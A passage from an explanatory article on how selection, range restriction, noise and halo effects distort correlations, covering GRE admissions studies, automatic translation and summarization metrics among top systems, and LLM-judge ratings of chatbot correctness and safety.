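| Valid, unrelated to the other measures | 0.84 | 60.0% | 55.1% |
| Same, but with 1.3 times the weight of each other measure | 0.09 | 60.0% | 55.1% |
| Valid, overlapping with the other measures | 0.003 | 62.8% | 60.8% |

(These correlations compare each score percentile with the share of students at that percentile who finish. Averaging removes most of the luck in individual outcomes, so 0.84 is far higher than any study of individual students would find.)

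The test in the first row is useless by construction, but selection makes its scores correlate at −0.248 with grades, letters and statements. The formula for four independent, equally weighted criteria gives nearly the same figure, −0.26. Admitted students with high test scores tend to be weaker on the measures that do predict success, so they finish less often. Huber and colleagues varied the acceptance rate in steps of five percentage points and found a negative slope even when the committee rejected only 5% of applicants.

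In the last row, the test is useful because dropping it lowers the completion rate by two percentage points. But its correlation with completion among admitted students is 0.003, even though their scores span nearly 80% of the range.

### Why a wide range of scores is no protection

Researchers often look for range restriction by comparing the spread of scores in their sample with the spread among all test-takers. Miller and colleagues did this in their reply. The middle half of their American students spanned 36 percentile points on the physics test, compared with 35 for all Americans who took it and planned to study physics. This is good evidence that the physics scores had not lost their spread. (The quantitative scores had. Their spread was about half that of the comparison group, according to the reply's own table, although its text says two thirds.)

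However, comparing spreads cannot detect compensatory selection. Range restriction leaves the expected gain in success from one more point on the test unchanged, but compensatory selection shrinks it, because admitted students with higher scores tend to be weaker in other ways. If two independent measures are equally useful and a committee admits the top 10% on their sum, the expected gain per point on either measure falls to about 29% of its value among all applicants. Huber and colleagues knew of no way to correct for this.

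They overstate the contrast with range restriction in one respect. In their simulations, the chance of finishing rises fastest among low scorers, and they report that the slope starts to fall steeply once the committee is selective enough to exclude applicants with very low scores. Excluding those applicants therefore contributes to the figure of 0.003.

The third row of the table suggests that the weight a committee gives the test matters a great deal, and a short derivation shows why. Suppose that T is the test score, O is everything else in the application, and the two are independent. Success is

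βT + γO + chance

and the committee admits applicants with the highest values of wT + O. If it is extremely selective, everyone it admits has nearly the same total, so O is roughly a constant minus wT. Substituting this into the expression for success shows that one more point on the test changes expected success by

β − γw

This slope is zero when w = β/γ, the weight that best predicts success. A very selective committee that used this weight would find that the test did not predict success among the students it admitted. A positive slope would mean that the committee had given the test too little weight, and a negative slope would mean too much. Small found the same pattern in his simulations. When the committee gave the GRE twice as much weight as research experience, although the two mattered equally, GRE scores had no significant correlation with performance among admitted students overall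 and a clearly negative one in the lower tier.

It is therefore risky to conclude from these studies that undergraduate grades predict success better than the GRE. Grades did predict completion at Vanderbilt and in physics, but this may be because committees gave them too little weight. The same caution applies to studies that find little value in grades, such as *Undergraduate GPA does not predict success in PhD programs*, which examined master's students at two minority-serving institutions.

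### Does a missing negative correlation show that a test is valid?

Huber and colleagues conclude, contrary to the usual reading, that studies finding no correlation between GRE scores and success among admitted students are evidence for the GRE. In their simulations, a valid test can have a positive, zero or negative correlation with success among these students, but a useless test used in compensatory selection has a negative one.

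The argument is sound if its assumptions hold, but they can fail in several ways. A useless test shows no correlation with success if the committee only checks that applicants meet a minimum score and never sees the scores themselves, or if nothing else in the application predicts success. Combining programs can also hide a negative correlation, because well-funded programs may have both higher-scoring students and higher completion rates.

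The expected size of the missing negative correlation depends especially on how well the rest of the application predicts success. Suppose a committee admits the top 10% of applicants on four independent, equally weighted measures, one of which is a useless test. If each of the other three measures correlates at 0.2 with completion among all applicants, the test should correlate at about −0.15 with completion among admitted students. If each correlates at only 0.1, the figure should be about −0.07. A 10% admission rate is plausible, since *Predictors of Student Productivity in Biomedical Graduate School Applications* describes a program that typically enrolls 80 to 90 students from 1,100 to 1,300 applications.

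The Vanderbilt confidence interval, converted to a correlation, runs from roughly −0.08 to 0.06. It rules out −0.15 but not −0.07, so whether the Vanderbilt result supports the GRE depends on a quantity that nobody has measured among applicants. When a committee rejects only 5%, the expected correlation is about −0.03 even with the more favorable figure of 0.2, and a study would need around 9,000 students to have a good chance of detecting it. It was easy to detect in the simulation because there were 10 million applicants.

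The simulated useless test is also an extreme case, because it consists of random numbers. A real test might predict success among applicants only because it overlaps with their grades. If test scores and grades correlate at 0.5 among applicants, admitting the top 44% on their sum removes that correlation among the admitted students, along with any correlation between the test and success. Yet the test gave the committee no information beyond what the grades provided. Such overlap is likely in physics, where undergraduate grades and physics scores still correlate at 0.28 among the American students in the sample. The lack of a negative correlation can therefore suggest that a test predicts success, but not that it is worth requiring.

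Negative correlations do sometimes appear. *Can the GRE predict valued outcomes?* (Bridgeman and Cline, 2022) discusses *Multi-institutional study of GRE scores as predictors of STEM PhD degree completion*, which covered four state universities. Men who left their programs had an average quantitative score of 742, compared with 723 for men who finished. Huber and colleagues list this study among those that found no relationship, and they would have taken a zero correlation as evidence that the test is valid. The men's result doesn't provide that evidence, but it doesn't prove the test useless either, since a valid test can also produce a negative correlation.

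Bridgeman worked for Educational Testing Service, which makes the GRE. In two highly selective chemistry programs, Bridgeman and Cline found that 30% of students in the lowest quarter of quantitative scores dropped out, against 14% in the highest quarter. If the committees let other strengths make up for low scores, a positive result like this is stronger evidence for the test than a zero would be, although it comes from only 315 students. In two computer engineering programs, the rates were 37% and 24%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

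### A program that ignored the scores

A more direct approach is to study students whose scores played no part in their admission. From 2007 to 2011, a Vanderbilt program for students from underrepresented groups recorded GRE scores but did not consider them. Its committee relied mainly on letters, personal statements and interviews. *The GRE over the entire range of scores lacks predictive ability* (Sealy, Saunders and colleagues, 2019) reports that the program admitted 32 students, with scores from the 1st to the 91st percentile. Compensatory selection on the GRE cannot explain a missing correlation among these students, because they did not have to make up for low scores.

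Of the 32 students, 28 earned doctorates, two left with master's degrees and two left because of health problems. Among the 28, GRE scores had no statistically significant association with publications, time to degree, fellowships or faculty ratings. (The authors mention a significant link between higher scores and worse ratings, but both of the confidence intervals they print include no effect.)

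This is good evidence that students with very low scores can succeed. Five of the 28 had both scores at or below the 30th percentile, and one of those five received the best faculty rating of all. It is much weaker evidence that scores are irrelevant. Sealy and colleagues write that they have "sufficient precision to rule out even mild relationships", but their intervals are too wide to do so. A quantitative score 20 percentile points higher was associated with 15% more publications (interval from 5% fewer to 39% more). For a difference of 40 points, the estimate from the same model is 32% more publications, with an upper limit of 93% more.

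The study also provides almost no evidence about who completes a doctorate, the main outcome in dispute, because nearly all the students did and the analysis left out those who did not. The program had chosen faculty mentors for their mentoring ability and gave students a supportive community, and the authors accept that good mentoring may have made scores matter less. Bridgeman and Cline conclude that the data "can neither support nor refute" the relevance of the GRE when a committee considers it alongside the rest of an application.

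Weissman cites a 1993 study of another program that ignored GRE scores in admission, with a very different result. In that program, which was in psychology, the scores correlated with later performance at 0.55 to 0.70. The two programs differed in subject, period and measures of success, so the gap between their results need not reflect the test itself. Programs that have since stopped asking for the GRE cannot help explain the gap, because they have no scores to compare with outcomes. To help, they would have to collect the scores and keep them from the admissions committee until the students had finished or left.

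## Automatic metrics against human ratings among the best systems

Developers of translation and summarization software can't pay people to grade every version they build, so they use an automatic *metric*, a formula or model that scores outputs. They trust it because its scores have correlated with human ratings in the past. Researchers usually test that correlation on a mix of good and bad systems, but developers mostly use metrics to compare good ones. Several studies from 2019 onward found that metrics whose scores correlated strongly with human ratings across all systems correlated much less across the best few.

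### Validating a metric

BLEU, the best-known translation metric, measures how many of a translation's short word sequences also appear in a human reference translation, with a penalty for translations that are too short. ROUGE compares summaries with a reference in a similar way. ROUGE-1 counts shared words and ROUGE-2 counts shared word pairs. The chrF metric compares sequences of characters. Newer metrics such as COMET and BERTScore use neural networks.

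To validate a metric, researchers collect the outputs of several systems for the same inputs and ask people to rate them. They average each system's human ratings and, separately, its metric scores, then correlate the two sets of averages. Each data point in this *system-level* correlation is one system, so a study with thousands of human ratings may have only a dozen points. Researchers can also calculate a within-prompt correlation across the outputs for each input and average the results.

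The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs the largest tests of this kind every year. In 2019 its organizers compared metrics with human ratings for 233 systems in 18 language pairs. Most metrics that used a reference translation had correlations above 0.8 with the human ratings.

### Keeping only the best systems

The organizers also recalculated the correlations after removing the systems that people had rated lowest. *Results of the WMT19 Metrics Shared Task* (Ma, Wei and colleagues, 2019) reports that BLEU's correlation with human ratings was 0.969 across all 22 English–German systems, below 0.5 for the top ten, and negative for the top six and the top four. In seven of the 18 language pairs, correlations fell toward zero or below as the set shrank to the top four systems.

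Results for summarization were less consistent. In *Re-evaluating Evaluation in Text Summarization*, Bhandari, Gour and colleagues (2020) collected summaries of 100 news articles from 25 recent systems. Eleven of the systems were extractive, meaning they copied sentences from the article, and 14 were abstractive, meaning they wrote new ones. Crowd workers checked which facts from a reference summary appeared in each system's summary. The researchers then kept only the top k systems by human score and progressively reduced k.

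- With extractive and abstractive systems together, correlations fell and some became negative. The same happened with older systems from a 2008 competition.
- Among the extractive systems alone, all three versions of ROUGE tested and one other metric correlated better as k shrank.
- Among the abstractive systems alone, ROUGE-2 stayed highly correlated with human scores at every k. But among systems from a 2009 competition, its correlation was negative for every k below 50.

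The contrast between the combined set and the separate ones looks like Simpson's paradox. If ROUGE-2 gives one type of system a larger advantage than human ratings do, it can rank systems well within each type but badly when the two types are combined. Bhandari and colleagues did not test these results for significance because they had so few systems.

The correlation between a metric and human ratings can fall among the best systems for at least three reasons. The human ratings of these systems vary less, which is known as range restriction. There are also fewer systems, so chance affects the correlation more. Finally, the metric may miss the differences between good systems or reward them wrongly. All three are a problem for a developer choosing between two top systems, but only the third means that the metric itself is worse at evaluating them.

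Range restriction and chance may be enough to explain the lower correlations among the best English–German systems. BLEU's correlation with human ratings was 0.81 among the 20 systems left after removing two exceptionally bad ones. Keeping only the top systems by human rating is a cutoff on one criterion, and the formula for that case predicts a correlation of about 0.64 among the top ten and 0.54 among the top four, even if BLEU tracks quality equally well throughout. With ten systems and a true correlation of 0.64, 95% of observed correlations would fall between roughly 0 and 0.9. With four systems and a true correlation of 0.54, the observed correlation would be negative about one time in six. If there is no true relationship and scores are normally distributed, every value between −1 and 1 is equally likely with four systems.

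### Outlier systems

A single very bad system can produce most of a high correlation. Suppose that 20 systems have unrelated metric scores and human ratings, and a 21st lies d standard deviations below the others on both. The correlation across all 21 is then about

r = d² / (21 + d²)

which is 0.54 for d = 5 and 0.83 for d = 10. The metric has detected one terrible system and has no ability to rank the other 20.

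Something similar happened in the 2019 data. *Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020) identified outlier systems by how far their human ratings lay from the median, relative to a measure of spread that extreme values barely affect. The table gives some of the paper's correlations. ESIM is a trained neural metric, and YiSi-2 compares a translation with the original sentence instead of a reference.

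| Language pair and metric | Systems | All systems | Without outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–German, BLEU | 22 | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| English–German, ESIM | 22 | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| English–German, YiSi-2 | 22 | 0.92 | −0.01 |
| English–Kazakh, BLEU | 11 | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| Gujarati–English, BLEU | 11 | 0.83 | 0.97 |
| English–Russian, YiSi-2 | 12 | −0.77 | 0.13 |

With all the English–German systems included, BLEU looks almost as good as ESIM. Without the two outliers, BLEU leaves about 34% of the variation in human ratings unexplained, compared with about 14% for ESIM. The last two rows show the opposite problem, in which a metric scores a bad system too high and removing that system makes the metric look better than it is. Reporting the correlations both with and without outliers avoids hiding this error. Mathur and colleagues suggest doing so in one place, but their final recommendations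 say to remove the outliers.

### Separating the number of systems from their quality

When Ma and colleagues removed weak systems, they made the set both better and smaller. Mathur and colleagues kept the number of systems fixed. They sorted the systems by human rating and calculated the correlation for the worst four, then moved up one system at a time until they reached the best four. They did the same with groups of eight.

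The correlation showed no consistent trend as the group moved up the ranking, whereas it should decline if metrics work less well on good systems. With groups of four, it varied widely. For German–English, BLEU's correlation was close to 1 for the systems ranked second to fifth and close to −1 for the top four. These groups share three systems, so replacing one system reversed the result.

The results for whole language pairs are also evidence against a simple effect of quality. In four pairs, the best systems were close to human quality. As weaker systems were removed, correlations fell in two of these pairs, stayed the same in one and rose in the other. Correlations also fell for English–Kazakh, where even the best systems were far from human quality.

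Among the studies of top systems from this period, this one does the most to separate the effect of having few systems from the effect of having good ones. As Mathur and colleagues acknowledge, it still cannot rule out a decline in metric quality, because most language pairs had only 10 to 15 systems. It also did not hold the spread constant, and four systems can be nearly tied in one part of the ranking and far apart in another.

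### Comparing only close competitors

In published research, a new summarization system typically beats the previous best by about 0.5 points of ROUGE-1 on a 100-point scale. In *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022) therefore examined how often human ratings and ROUGE put two systems in the same order when their ROUGE scores differed by at most that much. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ. When there are no ties, τ is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The data covered the 25 systems that Bhandari and colleagues had studied, from the REALSumm dataset, and 16 systems from the SummEval dataset.

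Across all pairs, ROUGE-1's τ was 0.45 on SummEval and 0.73 on REALSumm. For the close pairs it was 0.08 and 0.0, hardly better than chance. SummEval had 24 close pairs, a fifth of the 120 possible pairs, so a τ of 0.08 means that ROUGE-1 ranked 13 of them correctly and 11 incorrectly.

This is strong evidence against treating a gain of half a ROUGE point as proof of progress. It is not evidence that ROUGE works worse on similar systems than on different ones, because any imperfect metric approaches a coin toss as the gap between two scores approaches zero. To estimate how much of the fall this explains, suppose that the gaps in metric scores and human ratings are jointly normal with correlation r. If a metric's gap is x standard deviations, people agree with its ordering with probability

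Φ(rx / √(1 − r²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For normal scores, r = sin(πτ/2), so the τ for all pairs determines what to expect for the closest ones.

| Metric and dataset | τ, all pairs | τ, close pairs | Expected if the relationship is unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1, SummEval | 0.45 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| BERTScore, SummEval | 0.77 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| ROUGE-1, REALSumm | 0.73 | 0.00 | 0.11 to 0.22 |

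(The close pairs are the closest fifth on SummEval. The range for REALSumm assumes that they make up between a tenth and a fifth of the 300 pairs.)

The fall on SummEval is almost exactly what the smaller gaps predict, and BERTScore did somewhat better than predicted. ROUGE did worse than predicted on REALSumm, but chance could explain that. With 24 pairs, the margin of error would be about ±0.4 even if the pairs were independent. The human ratings add more noise. Deutsch and colleagues repeatedly drew two random samples of documents and ranked the systems by the human ratings in each. The two rankings agreed at a τ of only 0.8 to 0.85, even when the samples were as large as the full set of rated documents.

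Mathur and colleagues checked 1,362 pairs of translation systems. About a quarter of the pairs whose BLEU scores differed by 3 to 5 points showed no significant difference in human ratings. Gains of 1 to 2 points, the size most papers reported, corresponded to real improvements only about half the time.

### Metrics that disagree with one another

*Studying Summarization Evaluation Metrics in the Appropriate Scoring Range* (Peyrard, 2019) compared automatic metrics with one another because human ratings of excellent summaries were scarce. A search algorithm assembled about 1,760 summaries per topic from sentences in the source articles, optimizing one of five metrics at a time. Across the full range of summaries, the metrics agreed well, with pairwise τ between 0.65 and 0.87. Peyrard then kept only the summaries that beat a standard baseline on at least one metric, about 102 per topic. Among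 these, six of the ten metric pairs had a negative τ, and the highest τ was 0.28.

Peyrard argued that a narrower range could not explain the change, because the high-scoring summaries covered 38% of the full range of scores, and older summaries covering 35% of it had shown good agreement. But the selection rule, which kept a summary if it passed on *at least one* metric, could have caused much of the disagreement. The example of the two coins and the bell uses the same rule. If 5% of summaries pass on each of two unrelated metrics, nearly every summary kept has passed on exactly one, and the correlation between passing on one and passing on the other is −0.95 among those kept. The real metrics were strongly related, so the effect must have been smaller, but the search algorithm had also filled the pool with summaries that were exceptional on one metric in particular.

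Bhandari, Gour and colleagues (2020) answered Peyrard in *Metrics also Disagree in the Low Scoring Range*. They averaged each summary's scores over all their metrics and divided the range of averages into thirds. On the same competition data, the τ between BERTScore and ROUGE-1 was 0.57 overall, but within the thirds it rose from 0.09 in the lowest to 0.21 in the middle and 0.29 at the top. Other pairs of metrics varied, with no consistent decline toward the top.

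Bhandari and colleagues also retested a measure on which Peyrard had relied. It is the share of summaries that beat a given summary on every metric, out of those that beat it on at least one. This share falls as the given summary gets better, which had looked like growing disagreement among the metrics. The share fell in the same way when they replaced the metric scores with random numbers.

Their explanation, that summaries in any narrow range are similar and therefore hard to rank, is reasonable. But sorting summaries by their average score also selects on a composite of the metrics being compared, which lowers the correlations in every third. They also averaged only the statistically significant values of τ, which leaves out values near zero and probably overstates the agreement within each third. Since neither study had people rate the high-scoring summaries, neither could determine which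 metric to trust when the metrics disagreed.

### Systems tuned to a metric

The 2025 WMT competition provides better evidence that what separates good systems can really change. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) tested 48 metrics and judges on about 20 translation systems per language pair. It used *soft pairwise accuracy*, which measures how well a metric and human raters agree about which of two systems is better and how certain the difference is. Chance is about 0.5, and a control that used only the original sentences, without the translations, scored 0.509.

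GPT-4.1, used as a judge with a simple prompt, came first at 0.849. Surprisingly, chrF reached 0.789 and beat COMET22 (0.709), a neural metric trained on earlier human ratings, possibly because some developers had tuned their translation systems to do well on metrics like COMET. The organizers therefore repeated the analysis without the systems that might have been tuned this way, which left mostly general-purpose language models and public translation services.

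| Metric or judge | All systems | Without systems that may be tuned to metrics |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.849 | 0.840 |
| chrF | 0.789 | 0.786 |
| BLEU | 0.770 | 0.769 |
| COMET22 | 0.709 | 0.770 |

COMET22 improved by 0.06, while the other metrics barely changed. A smaller or more varied set of systems would probably have affected the other metrics too, so the tuned systems are the likely cause. Their developers had raised COMET scores more than the quality that people noticed. This comparison separates a real change from the effects of range and sample size better than the earlier studies do, although the remaining systems also differed from the others in type.

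The selection of systems may also have contributed, because the organizers relied partly on automatic metrics to choose which systems people would rate. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) warns that ranking by such metrics may favor systems that generate several translations and use a metric to choose among them. If the metrics used for selection resemble COMET22, this selection lowers COMET22's agreement with human ratings, both by narrowing the range of its scores and by favoring systems it overrates.

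A metric that ranks systems well may still rank individual translations poorly. On different translations of the same text, GPT-4.1 had an accuracy of 0.489, below chrF's 0.554. This could happen if GPT-4.1 makes many random errors, which cancel out when its scores are averaged over a test set. Among the extractive summarizers studied by Bhandari and colleagues, the metric MoverScore showed the reverse pattern, with a correlation with human scores of 0.74 for summaries of the same article but only 0.05 for system averages. Either those averages were too close together to rank, or MoverScore was consistently biased toward some systems, an error that averaging would not remove.

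### Scores above 0.9 in 2026

In the newest results, metrics appear to rank systems very well. *Hy-MT3* (2026) presents a set of translation models and TransRubric, a judge that grades translations against a rubric. On data from the 2026 WMT competition, covering eight translation directions, TransRubric had a soft pairwise accuracy of 0.920, and the best entry reached 0.924.

These figures are pairwise accuracies rather than correlations, and having 92% of pairs in the right order corresponds to a Kendall's τ of 0.84. They also depend on how much the translation systems differed in quality, since a wide range contains many easy pairs. Because chrF is a fixed formula, its score roughly indicates how easy the comparison was. That score rose from 0.789 in 2025 to 0.890 in 2026. The systems may have varied more in quality in 2026, but the competition also covered different translation directions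 and used a modified accuracy measure. The best entry was 0.060 ahead of chrF in 2025 and only 0.034 ahead in 2026, so most of its rise above 0.9 probably came from an easier test.

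## How correctness, completeness and safety ratings correlate in published studies

Researchers who grade the same chatbot answers on several criteria have found correlations between those criteria from slightly below zero to above 0.9. Selection can produce a low correlation, because a cutoff on a composite score weakens the correlations between its parts. Two criteria can also correlate weakly because they are unrelated, because the ratings are noisy, or because nearly every answer gets the same grade. A judge's general impression of an answer can raise correlations by influencing the grades on every criterion. Two studies from 2026 show how hard it is to tell these explanations apart.

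### Advice on repairing devices

For *Evaluating LLMs' Effectiveness on Real-World Consumer Device Repair Questions*, Rahman, Hasan and colleagues (2026) collected 991 Reddit questions about phone repair, computer repair and data recovery. Professional repairers wrote a reference answer to each. Six models answered every question in English and in Bangla, producing 11,892 answers. GPT-5.4 mini graded each answer from 1 to 5 on correctness, completeness and practicality and marked it as safe or unsafe, using a separate prompt for each criterion. The table gives Spearman correlations, which compare the order of the grades instead of their exact values.

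| Criteria | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Correctness and safety | 0.10 |
| Correctness and practicality | 0.11 |
| Correctness and completeness | 0.17 |
| Completeness and safety | 0.27 |
| Completeness and practicality | 0.57 |
| Practicality and safety | 0.63 |

All six correlations are statistically significant, but with so many answers this means only that they are unlikely to be exactly zero. Rahman and colleagues conclude that safety is only weakly related to technical quality, and that an answer can be practical while leaving out critical warnings. The correlation between safety and correctness fits the first conclusion. The second may be true of particular answers, but practicality and safety have the strongest correlation in the table.

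The three lowest correlations all involve correctness, the only criterion for which the judge saw the reference answer. This difference in procedure may matter more than any difference between the qualities themselves. To get a 5 for correctness, an answer had to cover "nearly all important technical points", which is close to the definition of completeness, so the two grades should correlate well above 0.17. Since they don't, the correlation of 0.10 between correctness and safety is poor evidence that correct advice and safe advice are unrelated.

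The practicality and safety prompts, by contrast, both told the judge to think of a non-expert user. Telling a beginner to pry out a glued battery is impractical and unsafe for much the same reason, so the definitions probably account for part of the 0.63 correlation.

Selection does not obviously explain the low correlations, because this study kept every answer. If it had discarded the lowest-scoring 43%, a correlation of 0.5 would have fallen to about 0.10, by the formula for a cutoff on a sum. Selection could have acted only earlier, when developers trained these models and chose which versions to release.

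### Risky language in medical answers

Doshi (2026), in *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk*, put 200 real patients' questions to six small models. Three judges (Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 3.5) scored each answer from 0 to 5 for risk-bearing language, such as instructions to change a dose or unhedged reassurance. For 50 of the questions, physicians had listed the claims a good answer must contain. A separate small language model checked which of these claims each answer supported, and Doshi calls the unsupported share the hallucination rate.

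Across the 300 answers to these questions, risk and hallucination correlated at −0.065, with a 95% interval from −0.18 to 0.05. Doshi concludes that the two are independent dimensions of safety.

The hallucination rate measures incompleteness as well as error, because it rises when an answer omits a required claim, even if everything in the answer is true. The risk score does not depend on whether advice is correct, so a correct insulin dose can receive the maximum of 5. A detailed answer may therefore have a high risk score and a low hallucination rate, while a careless answer has high values for both. These two patterns could cancel out and leave a correlation near zero, although the study did not test this.

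The correlation within single models ranged from −0.18 to 0.27. With only 50 answers per model, chance could produce about this much spread even if the true correlation were the same for every model. The six values average −0.05, so combining the models did not hide a strong relationship within each one. As in the repair study, each model gave one answer per question, and Doshi discarded none for scoring badly.

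### Noisy ratings

Random errors in ratings weaken correlations, an effect called *attenuation*. Its size depends on each rating's *reliability*, the share of the variance that comes from real differences between answers and not from error. If the errors in the two ratings are independent,

observed r = true r × √(reliability of the first rating × reliability of the second)

*How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (Han, Shin and colleagues, 2026) provides realistic values for rater reliability. Trained raters graded 60 one-sentence interpretations of remarks from interviews with teachers. A single rater's grades had a reliability of 0.545 for accuracy and 0.492 for coherence. If the true correlation between accuracy and coherence were 0.5, one rater's grades would correlate at 0.5 × √(0.545 × 0.492) = 0.26. Averaging three raters' grades would raise this to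 0.38.

Reliability also varies by criterion. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) reports how reliable judges were on HelpSteer2, a dataset of chatbot answers rated on several criteria. Their reliability was 0.66 to 0.89 for helpfulness and complexity but only 0.40 to 0.68 for coherence. Coherence would therefore tend to look less closely related to helpfulness than complexity does, even if the true correlations were equal.

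The medical study could have missed a correlation because of noise, but most of the plausible values are negative. The three judges' agreement on overall risk was 0.48, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. If that is roughly the reliability of one judge, the average of three has a reliability of about 0.74. If we also guess that the hallucination rate has a reliability of 0.5, the interval for the true correlation runs from about −0.30 to 0.08. The true correlation could be as high as 0.5 only if the hallucination rate were almost pure noise.

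Noise alone is also unlikely to hide a strong link between correctness and safety in the repair study. Since a true correlation cannot exceed 1, the observed 0.63 between practicality and safety implies that the safety marks have a reliability of at least 0.4, if the errors are independent. A true correlation of 0.5 between correctness and safety would then appear as 0.10 only if the correctness grades had a reliability of 0.1 or less. (The yes-or-no safety scale weakens correlations too, but when answers split about evenly it does so by only about a fifth.)

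Correcting for attenuation can change a result considerably. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compares how models described themselves with how people rated their behavior. For verbosity the correlation was 0.40, but noise in the ratings limited the possible correlation to 0.56, so the corrected value is 0.40/0.56 = 0.71. The correction also enlarges the margin of error in the same proportion, and with 25 models that margin was about ±0.4 before correction.

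Noise and range restriction partly overlap as explanations, because selecting good answers makes ratings less reliable even if the judge is just as accurate. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) simulated a judge that made mistakes on 4.72% of yes-or-no checklist items. With that same error rate, a standard reliability coefficient was 0.01 when the answers came from a narrow range of quality and 0.68 when they came from a wide one. A correction for attenuation therefore has to use the reliability for the same set of answers as the correlation, since the reliability from a more varied set will correct too little.

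### Grades near the top of the scale

Judges often give high grades to almost everything. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) tested 12 judges on 5,000 prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. On a 10-point scale, some judges gave even the rejected answers an average between 7 and 8. On a 5-point scale, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model gave both answers the same grade for 42% of the prompts, and InternLM2.5 did so for 69%.

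Such a *ceiling effect* weakens correlations because the grades don't distinguish good answers from excellent ones. Suppose two qualities correlate at 0.5, but for each quality a judge gives 90% of answers the top grade and the other 10% the same lower grade. The grades then correlate at about 0.25. In the study by Han and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave 59 of the 60 interpretations the top score for coherence. Any correlation with those scores would depend entirely on the one remaining interpretation.

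Ceiling effects don't explain the low correlations in the repair study. Answers about computer repair averaged 3.0 for correctness in English and 2.6 in Bangla, and the judge marked about 60% and 57% of them as safe. GPT-5.4 came close to the maximum for completeness on data recovery, with an average of 4.8 in English, but Llama 4 averaged 3.0 on the same questions. The medical study may have a floor effect, because every model's average risk score was between 1.2 and 1.5 on a scale from 0 to 5.

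Scores in UltraFeedback, a large dataset of answers graded by GPT-4, are also skewed toward the maximum. Girrbach and colleagues therefore used only its rejected answers in one of their tests. This gave them a better spread of grades for comparing judges, but it would be risky for studying correlations between criteria, because keeping only the rejected answers is itself selection on an overall score.

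### One impression, several grades

A rater who likes an answer may grade it generously on everything. This is called the *halo effect*, and it can make unrelated criteria look related. To see its size, suppose each grade is the sum of a true quality with variance 1, a general impression with variance h that affects both criteria equally, and independent noise with variance n. If the impression is unrelated to the true qualities, then

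observed r = (true r + h) / (1 + h + n)

With n = 1, the observed correlation is 0.25 both when the true correlation is 0.5 and there is no halo, and when the two qualities are unrelated and h = 2/3. Readers therefore cannot tell a real relationship from a halo by the observed correlation alone.

The clearest evidence comes from the SummEval dataset, in which three experts and five crowd workers graded the same 1,600 news summaries for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (Haldar, Cho et al., 2026) reports that the crowd workers' grades on the four criteria were almost interchangeable, while the experts' grades were not. Because both groups graded the same summaries, selection and the range of quality cannot explain the difference. The most natural explanation is a stronger halo effect among the crowd workers.

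In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) had four judges compare answers to the 500 difficult user queries in the Arena-Hard Auto benchmark. The judges graded correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and were told not to mix the criteria, but scores for most pairs of criteria still correlated above 0.93. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) likewise warns that judges often conflate criteria such as fluency and relevance.

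Each judge produced all its grades in a single response, but this may not fully explain the correlation between them. When Feuer and colleagues asked for one criterion at a time, the grades changed substantially but the ranking of the models did not. Some of the correlation may also be real, since a more capable model can be better on several criteria at once.

A simple halo effect also explains some of their judges' grades better than others'. If an overall impression drives the separate grades, those grades should predict the judge's overall verdict. The grades explained about 74% of the variation in GPT-4o-mini's verdicts, but only 10% to 13% for DeepSeek-R1-32B when it did not reason first. DeepSeek-R1-32B either based its verdicts on something other than the graded criteria or gave very erratic verdicts.

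A judge may also grade something other than the criterion it was given. Across the five models that Han and colleagues compared, the judge's correctness scores had a rank correlation of 0.90 with people's ratings of coherence but only 0.21 with their ratings of accuracy. Five models are too few for a firm conclusion, but the result is a reason to check what a judge's "correctness" scores measure before interpreting their correlation with safety.

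The repair study's separate prompts reduce the risk of a halo effect but do not eliminate it, because the same judge still read the same answer each time. The judge had no reference answer for completeness, practicality and safety, so it may have relied more on a general impression when scoring them. That would help explain why these three criteria correlate more strongly with one another than with correctness.

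### Combining models and questions

Differences between models can raise or lower a combined correlation. The table gives the results for the English answers to the 83 questions about faulty displays and graphics, the largest group of computer questions in the repair study.

| Model | Average correctness | Share of answers judged safe |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 3.48 | 0.87 |
| Claude 4.6 | 3.12 | 0.55 |
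| Qwen 3.6 | 3.07 | 0.40 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 3.00 | 0.72 |
| Gemini 3.1 | 2.82 | 0.40 |
| Llama 4 | 2.43 | 0.78 |

Across the first five models, average correctness and safety correlate at 0.76. Adding Llama 4 reduces this to 0.12, because its answers ranked last for correctness but second for safety. Rahman and colleagues describe its advice on data recovery as cautious but less informative. As with the outlier translation systems, the correlation depends heavily on which models a study includes.

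The correlations over all 11,892 answers are less sensitive to this choice. For the display questions, differences between models account for only about 14% of the variance in safety marks, and the rest comes from differences between answers from the same model. Stronger models may differ even less. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) reports that differences between ten frontier models accounted for only 1.9% to 4.2% of the variance in judges' scores on three of four sets of test questions.

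Combining questions probably inflated the 0.63 correlation between practicality and safety. Answers about phones tended to score low on both, because phone repairs often involve fragile parts and batteries that can catch fire. Calculating the correlation separately for each question would remove the effect of such differences between questions.

### Data that would separate the explanations

To test whether selection explains a low correlation, a researcher needs the answers that selection would remove. The researcher can generate many answers to each question with models of widely different ability and have the judge grade all of them on every criterion. If selection is responsible, the correlation should be clearly higher in this pool than among the answers with the highest composite scores, and the difference should be close to the one calculated from the selection formulas. If the correlation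 is just as low in the pool, selection on the composite score does not explain it.

The other explanations need different checks.

| Explanation | Check | Expected result if it is right |
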